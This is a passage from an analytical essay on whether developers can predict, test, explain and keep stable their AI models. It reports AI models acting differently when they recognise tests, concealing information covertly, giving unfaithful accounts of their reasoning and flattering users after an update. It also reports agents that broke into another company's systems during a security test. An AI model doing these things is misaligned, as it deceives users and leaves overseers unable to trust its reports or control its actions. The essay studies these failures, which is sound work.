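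None of these explanations yet lets a developer predict how strongly a given model will react. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on its general test by 13.4. It then trained models from four other families on insecure code, using two random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training) for each. Its analysis had to allow for an effect that was significant with one seed but not the other. It also notes that another team found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model.

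These researchers chose bad training data on purpose, so their results do not show that such misalignment is common in released models. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. They also fully reversed the effect of the insecure code with 200 good examples. The results still reflect badly on developers' foresight, because outside researchers discovered this property in a model that OpenAI had already released.

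OpenAI can now foresee this failure to some extent. The toxic feature sometimes grew stronger before tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment, and Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. Developers can watch for this feature because researchers have already seen what happens when it grows stronger.

### What testing can miss

A developer that cannot predict a behaviour may still catch it by testing the model before release, though this is less likely the rarer the behaviour is. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 conversations. The probability that the behaviour does not appear in any of 300 independent test conversations is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. If the released model then has a million conversations a day, the behaviour will occur in about 1,000 of them. The developer would need about 3,000 test conversations to have a 95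 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3 million for a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by extracting more information from each test. Developers usually record only whether a query led to a harmful answer. But a model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate that probability for each query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

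In one set of forecasts about misuse, a forecasting method used 900 queries to estimate the highest probability of harm from any query among 90,000. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. This is better than guessing, but with an error of that size, a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer too confident. Across the main experiments, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

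The method also assumes that queries after release will resemble those in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour seemed well behaved in standard tests, however much insecure code the mixture contained. But when their instructions mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the amount of insecure code in the mixture. The pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Asking more of the standard questions would probably not have revealed the misalignment.

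Microsoft had a similar problem in February 2023, when it gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. During a conversation of about two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a reporter for *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to answer in a tone the company had not intended, and soon limited each session to five questions. The company had designed the product for searching and had not fully anticipated that people would talk to it for hours. Its chief technology officer told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. That may be too generous, since testers could also have held long conversations if they had thought to do so.

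Models can also surprise their developers during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) give evidence that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on whether someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI jointly studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against deception before acting, and then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike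 those in the training. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The reduction in covert actions may be partly due to the models recognising the tests. Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and after the training they mentioned more often that someone might be evaluating them. The rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the thought of being tested from the reasoning, and less common when they added it.

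Training aimed only at improving capabilities can make models recognise tests, as training against deception can. During one capabilities-only run, the share of cases in which a model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Ordinary progress in capabilities may therefore make tests less informative.

OpenAI also tried the method on conversations closer to everyday use, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception in these conversations fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns against comparing these figures directly with the others because it measured them differently. It does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but mentions the models' awareness of being tested as one possible reason.

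In the study, Apollo Research found no sign that the models were hiding a long-term plan, and found that they often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly or misbehaved even when they guessed it correctly. But the models were at least a generation behind those of late 2026, and the problem persists. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader will reward.

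If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, developers learn little about how it will behave with customers from running more tests that it recognises, even 3 million of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled testers in a comparable way. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to reduce their emissions when they detected laboratory conditions. But people at Volkswagen had put the program there deliberately, as Thompson had put the trap in his compiler, whereas test results may mislead even the developer of a trained model.

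### Predicting the goal instead of the moves

Developers might not need to predict a model's actions if they can predict the outcome. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* supports this with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have specified a move for every position because there are too many. They also played worse than Kasparov, so a program limited to moves they would have chosen could not have beaten him. They gave up the ability to predict Deep Blue's moves, but were rightly confident that the moves would tend towards a win.

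Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast general AI with a toaster. The toaster's designer imagines bread and a heating element and makes sure the two work together. If someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire, because the designer never considered that. Developers cannot use the same method to make a system safe when it works in thousands of situations nobody has considered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare their position to that of an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. They admit this sounds unconvincing, but doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible for a general intelligence.

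In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can predict all the decisions of a system more intelligent than any human. He argues that anyone who could predict them all could make the same decisions and would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof applies only to exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often foresee the overall result without knowing the steps, as they can with many physical processes.

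The Deep Blue argument is sound for Deep Blue. The rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, and the programmers built Deep Blue to search for moves that lead to a win. It could only make chess moves, so an unexpected way of winning endangered no one. The programmers could also watch it play and see whether it won.

An AI assistant differs on each of these points. Developers try to instil its goal through training, but emergent misalignment shows that training can instil something else. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may not know precisely what the overall goal is, or may know it only vaguely. Even a clear goal can leave out things that matter. A user who asks for the cheapest possible holiday may get it, but be horrified to learn that the assistant lied to the hotel about her age to get a discount. Developers also cannot rely on watching what the assistant does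 in tests, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that a system's makers must verify what it is trying to do, and they distinguish hope from an assurance that an unsafe system would not receive. Their argument therefore relieves developers of predicting particular acts only if they can establish the system's disposition. A customer does not need a company to foresee every sentence its assistant will write, but she does need it to know whether the assistant will be honest with her and keep to what she asked. Deep Blue's programmers knew their program's goal because they had written it themselves, whereas the developer of a language model has to infer the model's goal from its behaviour and from whatever researchers can discover about its internal workings.

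## Whether someone must be able to explain the system

Developers who cannot predict what a model will do might still be able to explain its behavior afterwards, as investigators can explain a crash nobody foresaw. Koskinen argues that many AI systems fail her rule for instruments because nobody can explain them. She writes about research, but people outside it depend on AI in much the same way and usually have fewer ways to check it.

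### Koskinen's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check, so they need to trust the people behind it.
2. For an instrument, this means trusting someone who understands it and takes responsibility for it.
3. Some AI systems are opaque to everyone, including their developers.
4. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a system that nobody understands.

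If all four are true, a scientist who uses such a system has nobody she can reasonably trust to vouch for it, as engineers can vouch for a bridge they built. Koskinen argues that philosophers have no adequate account of why relying on AI is acceptable. She considers AI extremely useful and does not ask scientists to give it up.

The word "informed" matters in the last premise because anyone can accept the blame for a machine. Someone who takes informed responsibility can also explain what the machine does, why its results deserve belief, and what value choices affect them. A researcher who sorts thousands of online comments into abusive and acceptable ones has to decide what counts as abusive, and her colleagues can ask how she decided and object. A neural network that sorts the same comments also applies some standard, but nobody may be able to say what it is.

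### Ordinary and essential opacity

The claim that some AI is opaque to everyone rests on a distinction by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. This is often temporary, since she can learn. A process is essentially opaque to her if she could never know all of this, given the kind of creature she is. Humphreys argued in 2009 that scientists' computer simulations were already opaque in this second sense, because they were too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

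Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that "knowing" a computation would require a person to have access to every step and be able to check each one in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can do this for a program that prints "hello world". She doesn't have to think about every electrical signal, because once she knows how a component works she can take its results as given. Even with such shortcuts, checking a large simulation would take more time and memory than a person has.

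A trained neural network allows few shortcuts of this kind, because nobody knows what most of its parts do. As Duede points out, anyone who has the model can read all the numbers inside it, and in that mathematical sense it is fully transparent. But people cannot say what the numbers mean in terms of the model's subject, such as tumours or galaxies, or how they combine to produce an answer. Companies also keep some details of their models secret, but they could end that kind of opacity by publishing them.

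### Reliability in place of explanation

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can survey a large computation, but they don't think anyone needs to. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another. In the same way, scientists may believe the results of a reliable simulation without being able to follow it.

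Scientists can judge whether a simulation is reliable in four ways. They can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. They can test for robustness by checking whether differently built models agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other populations on a map grid. They can look at the program's past successes and failures. Finally, they can ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence on its own.

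These checks have to be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers is useless if its random number generator produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable methods behind each result and admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Koskinen replies that this describes well what scientists do but does not distinguish trust from reliance or mention anyone's responsibility. This is a fair reading of the theory, since a machine has no obligations to the people who rely on it. Computational reliabilism replaces trust in someone who understands the system with reliance on the system itself. But it still requires some trust, because people carry out the checks and report the results, and a scientist who did not do the validation has to trust those who did.

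It is also harder to apply to a language model than to a simulation. Verification needs a specification, which a simulation's equations provide, but no equations define an honest or helpful answer. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they were trained on much of the same text, because they may have learned the same mistakes. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) objects to relying on past performance because only mature software has been used widely enough to have a sufficient record, and much scientific software is experimental. Developers can still validate a model by comparing its answers with the facts, but only where somebody knows the facts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

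A good validation score may also mean very little. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), which extends Durán's theory to machine learning, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and reported about 95 per cent accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the first result was not just an artefact of the training. Durán argues that they were still not justified in believing, on the basis of a person's face, that the person was a criminal. In his view, a reliable algorithm needs sound scientific practice and the scrutiny of a research community as well as good technical performance.

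Durán also thinks that looking inside the network would not have helped. It would have revealed which facial measurements led to a verdict, and using those measurements to justify the verdict would be circular. That seems right about justifying a verdict, but explanations can also give people reasons to reject one. If Wu and Zhang had found that their network was responding to the lighting, they would have known that its accuracy was worthless. Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanations could make a similar argument.

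Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque AI can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, however accurate it usually is. A doctor who cannot tell whether the system has gone wrong with a particular patient has only its general record to rely on. That record may be enough for a hospital choosing between two systems, since the hospital is interested in averages, but the doctor wants to know whether the system is wrong about this patient.

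### AlphaFold2

The best-known success of opaque AI in science is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Nobody fully understands how it arrives at its predictions, yet biologists have good reason to rely on it. According to Ortmann, they need convincing empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have evaluated it properly.

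Biologists had a good source of such evidence in CASP, a regular competition that began in 1994. Teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public, so they cannot look up the answers, and the organisers judge the results. AlphaFold2 did so well in the 2020 round that many people described the prediction problem as solved.

On Ortmann's account, we can rely on a system without trusting someone who understands it, but we still have to trust the people who tested it. The testers need not work for the developer. Someone who thinks poorly of Google could still have excellent reasons to use AlphaFold2, because CASP's organisers set the test and scored the predictions. The example therefore supports relying on opaque AI, but gives little support for trusting its developers.

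Koskinen commented on a draft of Ortmann's paper, but both of her own papers on the subject came out before his. Her argument about values suggests part of an answer. Biologists who use AlphaFold2 avoid the half of her problem that concerns value-laden choices, because the shape of a protein does not depend on what anyone thinks is fair or decent, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first still faces it.

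AlphaFold2 also makes mistakes, including in parts of a structure to which it gives high confidence scores. In one protein, two building blocks scored 93.9 and 90.5 out of 100, but the predicted positions of their side chains were wrong. Researchers discovered this by comparing the prediction with experimental data, which doesn't exist for most proteins. AI systems have predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters have determined a few hundred thousand. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that scientists mostly accept the predictions without checking them first and build further models on them, for example in the search for new drugs, and that experiments come much later.

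Those later experiments still protect patients. A company that designs a drug around a wrongly predicted protein will probably lose time and money when the drug fails in the laboratory, well before any patient takes it. Rathkopf (2025) argues in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* that scientists can rely on systems such as AlphaFold and the weather model GenCast, even though they tend to make plausible errors, because of how scientists build the models and screen the results. On this view, much of the reliability comes from the scientific work around the model, so a user who did none of that work would get less reliable results.

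### From proteins to general assistants

AlphaFold2 only predicts protein structures, and experimenters can measure how accurate each prediction is. A test on a hundred proteins is evidence of how well it will do on the next one, because the task is the same. People ask a general assistant for help with very different tasks, such as translating a poem, planning a divorce and explaining a rash. Good performance on the first two would be little evidence of good performance on the third.

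Many of its answers also have no agreed standard of correctness. A developer can compare advice about a rash with a dermatologist's diagnosis. It's harder to say what would count as a correct answer to someone who asks whether to forgive her brother, and she may never find out whether the advice was good. The value choices that Koskinen worries about are the substance of such an answer.

A specialist in operations research, commenting on Schliesser's essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), contrasts how developers train ordinary machine learning models and language models. They train an ordinary model to answer a specific question well by a specific measure, so they can explain why it should be good at that question even if they can't explain a particular answer. They do not train a language model for the particular problems its users give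 it.

Ortmann's argument can still apply to parts of what an assistant does. If the assistant writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, even if no one understands how the assistant found the proof. A programmer can test the assistant's code by running it, though she may not think of every case in which it could fail. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes falsifiability one of three requirements for AI agents that people use as sources of knowledge, along with competence and virtues such as honesty. Falsifiability is easiest to secure for proofs and code. For personal advice, a user depends much more on the assistant's honesty, the requirement developers find hardest to test.

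### Taking responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, defends trust in the developers themselves. He first narrows the problem by arguing that many AI models, such as decision trees, are not opaque and often perform as well as neural networks on well-structured data. Opaque models can also be harmless if scientists use them to find hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. Koskinen agrees about this use and says she is worried about AI results that scientists offer as justification for a claim.

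For the remaining cases, Peters distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. The first requires fully understanding how the system works inside. The second requires only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning and that this standard is far too demanding. The parents of a three-year-old are responsible for the damage he causes, even though they often have no idea why he did it and his brain is more complex than any existing AI. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, so by the first standard nobody, including the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions.

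The example of the child gives Peters little support. When the parents promise to pay for anything he breaks, their host knows whom to hold responsible, but she would still be wise to move her vase because he might break it. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in her answer of May 2024, which Peters quotes in his second reply. She wrote that AI developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for developing tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. Peters had worried that her view would excuse developers, but under it they are still to blame for what they build, even if nobody can rely on them to know how it works.

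The comparison with scientists is harder to answer. Koskinen anticipated it in 2023, arguing that scientists do not offer the hidden workings of their minds as evidence. They give reasons that others can examine, and research communities have developed methods for catching typical human errors. People know much less about AI's errors. One experiment she describes used a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of psychedelic colours. Wherever the patch appeared in a picture, image classifiers reported a toaster. She writes that people would probably notice a seagull classified as a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible.

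In *Living with Uncertainty* (June 2024), Peters answers that AI systems can also come with reasons that others can examine. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and supports her diagnosis by pointing to the plaques, her training and her record of correct diagnoses. He argues that if these reasons are enough, a model's developers could supply much the same. The tools LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to a model's output, which can reveal, for example, that a person's gender affected a decision. Because the estimates may be wrong, developers check them by hiding the supposedly important features and seeing whether the model gets worse, or by comparing several tools. They can remove a feature that has no useful influence, retrain the model and check again.

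Peters denies having said that reliability is enough. He also asks, among other things, that independent experts verify the model, that scientists take part in its design, and that the explanations be faithful enough to what the model does. He accepts that current tools may be far from meeting this standard. He suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so uncertainty about how a model works reduces the trust its developers deserve but does not eliminate it.

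Among these replies, only his preserves trust in developers for what they know and do. He is also right that Koskinen's rule is too strict if it requires full understanding. Scientists could manage with less, as long as someone knew enough about a system to say where it would work and where it would probably fail. The maker of a mercury thermometer knows this without tracking every atom. But the methods Peters describes suit a classifier, which has a limited set of input features and gives one output at a time. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words, each of which can depend on anything said earlier in the conversation. Its developer cannot remove a tendency to flatter by deleting an input feature. By Peters' conditions, the developer of a general assistant deserves less trust, at least until its staff can explain such a model much better.

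### How much developers can explain

Schliesser wrote in June 2026 that neither users nor engineers can follow a language model's steps while it produces its output, and that it is by no means obvious they could always reconstruct those steps afterwards. His main concern is what happens after an accident. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators read its flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. If they cannot rule out a possible cause, they may guard against it anyway. After an accident involving a language model, investigators might establish that its output contributed, but not which instructions or internal states led to that output. The developer would then find it harder to prevent a similar accident.

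Researchers have made some progress in reconstructing how a model reached a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from interpretable features and traced how those features influenced one another and the answer. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active and helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step and had not merely memorised the answer.

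The method gave its inventors a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. A person needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The substitute may also work differently from the model it stands in for. Someone who knows how a model found the capital of Texas still does not know whether it will be honest with a customer next week. Koskinen's rule requires knowledge of the instrument, but researchers can so far explain only some of its outputs.

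Asking the model to explain itself is much quicker. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can be very useful. Another commenter on Schliesser's essay describes a model that screened texts for explicit sex and let through a story in which the characters' attraction was only implied. The model had written in its reasoning that the instructions covered only explicit sex, so the person in charge could see how to change them.

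A model's explanation of its reasoning may still differ from what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of it, and to do addition in some other way.

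Another team at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model changed its answer to the one suggested, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may need its written reasoning to reach the answer, which gives readers a better chance of seeing what it is doing.

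In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can warn a developer of trouble only while people or other programs can understand that reasoning and it is still related to how the model acts. OpenAI has better access to Astra than anyone else, but customers who hoped that someone there could read the model's reasoning for them have reason to expect less of that help now.

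## Changes to a model after release

A developer's tests and explanations apply only to the version it examined. The developer can change the product for everyone overnight without changing its name, price or interface. If the change alters how the product behaves and nobody tells the users, it is called a silent update.

### What a product name covers

A chatbot is a service with several parts, and the model is only one of them. The service first adds a system prompt to the user's question. This is a set of standing instructions from the company that the user normally doesn't see. The service may then choose between several models, sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The model's weights, another name for its parameters, determine how probable each possible next token is. Serving software runs this calculation on the company's chips and picks one token after another until the answer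 is complete. Safety filters may block the question or the answer. If the model can search the web or run code, the answer also depends on those tools.

The company can change any of these parts without changing the others. New weights require further training and can affect the answer to any question. Changing the system prompt only requires editing text. A routing change sends some users to a different model without altering the models themselves. A fault in the serving software can make a good model write nonsense, and a stricter filter may block questions that the old one allowed. A search tool may also return different pages from day to day, so answers can change even when the developer has done nothing.

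### Moving names and fixed snapshots

Companies that build their own products on a model usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They may be able to choose between a moving name, which refers to whatever version the developer currently offers under it, and a snapshot, a dated version that the developer promises not to retrain. A company that builds on a snapshot can test it thoroughly, and can test its successor before switching. People who use a chatbot app generally get the moving name. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same name.

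A snapshot gives less protection than it seems to, because it fixes the weights but not the serving software or the filters around them. Developers also retire old snapshots. In 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI for keeping its snapshots for only a few months, which forced companies that built on them to keep moving to new versions. A retirement date gives those companies time to prepare, but they still have to switch models eventually. They can avoid this only by using a model with public weights, since anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it for as long as they like.

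Users of the apps depend on the developer to tell them about changes. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all made new promises in 2025 and 2026 about how they would announce or explain changes, each after something had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that led GPT-4o to flatter its users is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

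The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can together push a model towards flattery, as some invented scores show. Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and two new signals each score them 0.4 and 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with 15 per cent of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.645, so a team that tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong. If both are added, each with 15 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training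 will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI did test the combined model, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable measurements and released the update.

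OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

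Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The evidence comes from OpenAI, and few outsiders could check what happened in training. But the account is easier to believe because it includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as the testers' doubts. By this account, OpenAI chose the change, examined it in four ways and still did not foresee its effect. More of the same testing would not have helped much. An A/B test asks people whether they like the answers, and flattery pleases the people who would have to report it, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI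 more confident. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since it had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for the model discouraged such behavior.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

OpenAI knew that it had changed its model, but in August 2025 several Claude models began giving worse answers even though Anthropic had not meant to change how they behaved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

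On 5 August, the service began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unintentionally made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some users were affected far more than others, because the service tended to keep a conversation on whichever server had first answered it.

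Another bug caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions. The third was harder to find, and its effect came and went depending on such things as whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. When a model chooses its next token, the software first narrows the choice to the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among improbable tokens, but under some conditions it dropped the most probable one. The cause was a fault in the compiler that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. Anthropic had been using a workaround for a related problem since December 2024, which had concealed the fault. Its engineers removed the workaround when they believed they had solved the problem properly, and the fault began to affect users. Thompson warned that a compiler can be used to sabotage the work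 of honest programmers who depend on it, but this fault was accidental.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which user conversations its engineers could read. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified the causes.

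Many users suspected that Anthropic was giving them a worse model to save money. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and the technical detail in its account supports the denial. But a customer who noticed worse answers in August could not have known whether a bug or deliberate cost-cutting had caused them. Using a fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected her either, because the model's weights had not changed.

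### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025, after a change to a few lines of its written instructions, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. xAI said that an employee had altered these instructions, called the system prompt, without authorisation at 3:15 in the morning, in a change that bypassed the company's review procedures (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to prevent staff from changing the prompt without review and to publish it so that the public could comment on every change.

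Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on the night of 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. xAI found which instructions were responsible by removing lines and comparing the results. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep the exchange engaging, so Grok tended to answer extremist posts with extremist replies.

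None of these lines mentions Hitler, and someone reviewing them might have expected nothing worse than rudeness. But xAI had also been deliberately steering the chatbot in a risky direction. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend, the company had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims to the published prompt, where anyone could read it. Publication helps only if the service is using the published instructions, and xAI said that other, outdated ones had been included by mistake.

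A published prompt also omits everything else that shapes a model's answers. In February 2025, xAI removed an instruction that protected Musk and Donald Trump from being named as major sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers on the subject were still softer in tests that April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other form of control. This is a guess, since a chatbot's answers vary anyway, but nobody outside xAI could rule it out.

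If xAI's explanation of the May incident is true, one employee could make Grok promote his own political concerns publicly across X. Users who trust a company therefore rely both on its managers being honest and on its controls over what staff can change. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so users had reason to wonder whether the employee's action was as contrary to the company's wishes as xAI said.

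### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the bugs of 2025, but it failed to catch another decline in quality the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March, it tried to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's pause by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests had found no harm, but one test in a later, broader set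 showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

By 20 April, Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three. Its human and automated reviewers had approved the faulty code, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems, partly because staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public version (InfoQ, 2026).

Stella Laurenzo, a user, published an independent audit of 6,852 session files containing more than 230,000 actions. InfoQ reports that she found Claude reasoning less deeply and editing code before studying it. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms. She had kept her records, and the tool had logged its work in detail. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such records to compare.

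Companies that used the same models through the API were unaffected, because Anthropic had changed only the products built around the models. The 2025 bugs, however, had also affected API customers. Whether a change reaches customers therefore depends on which part of the service it affects, and they usually learn this only when the developer explains what happened.

### What outsiders can measure

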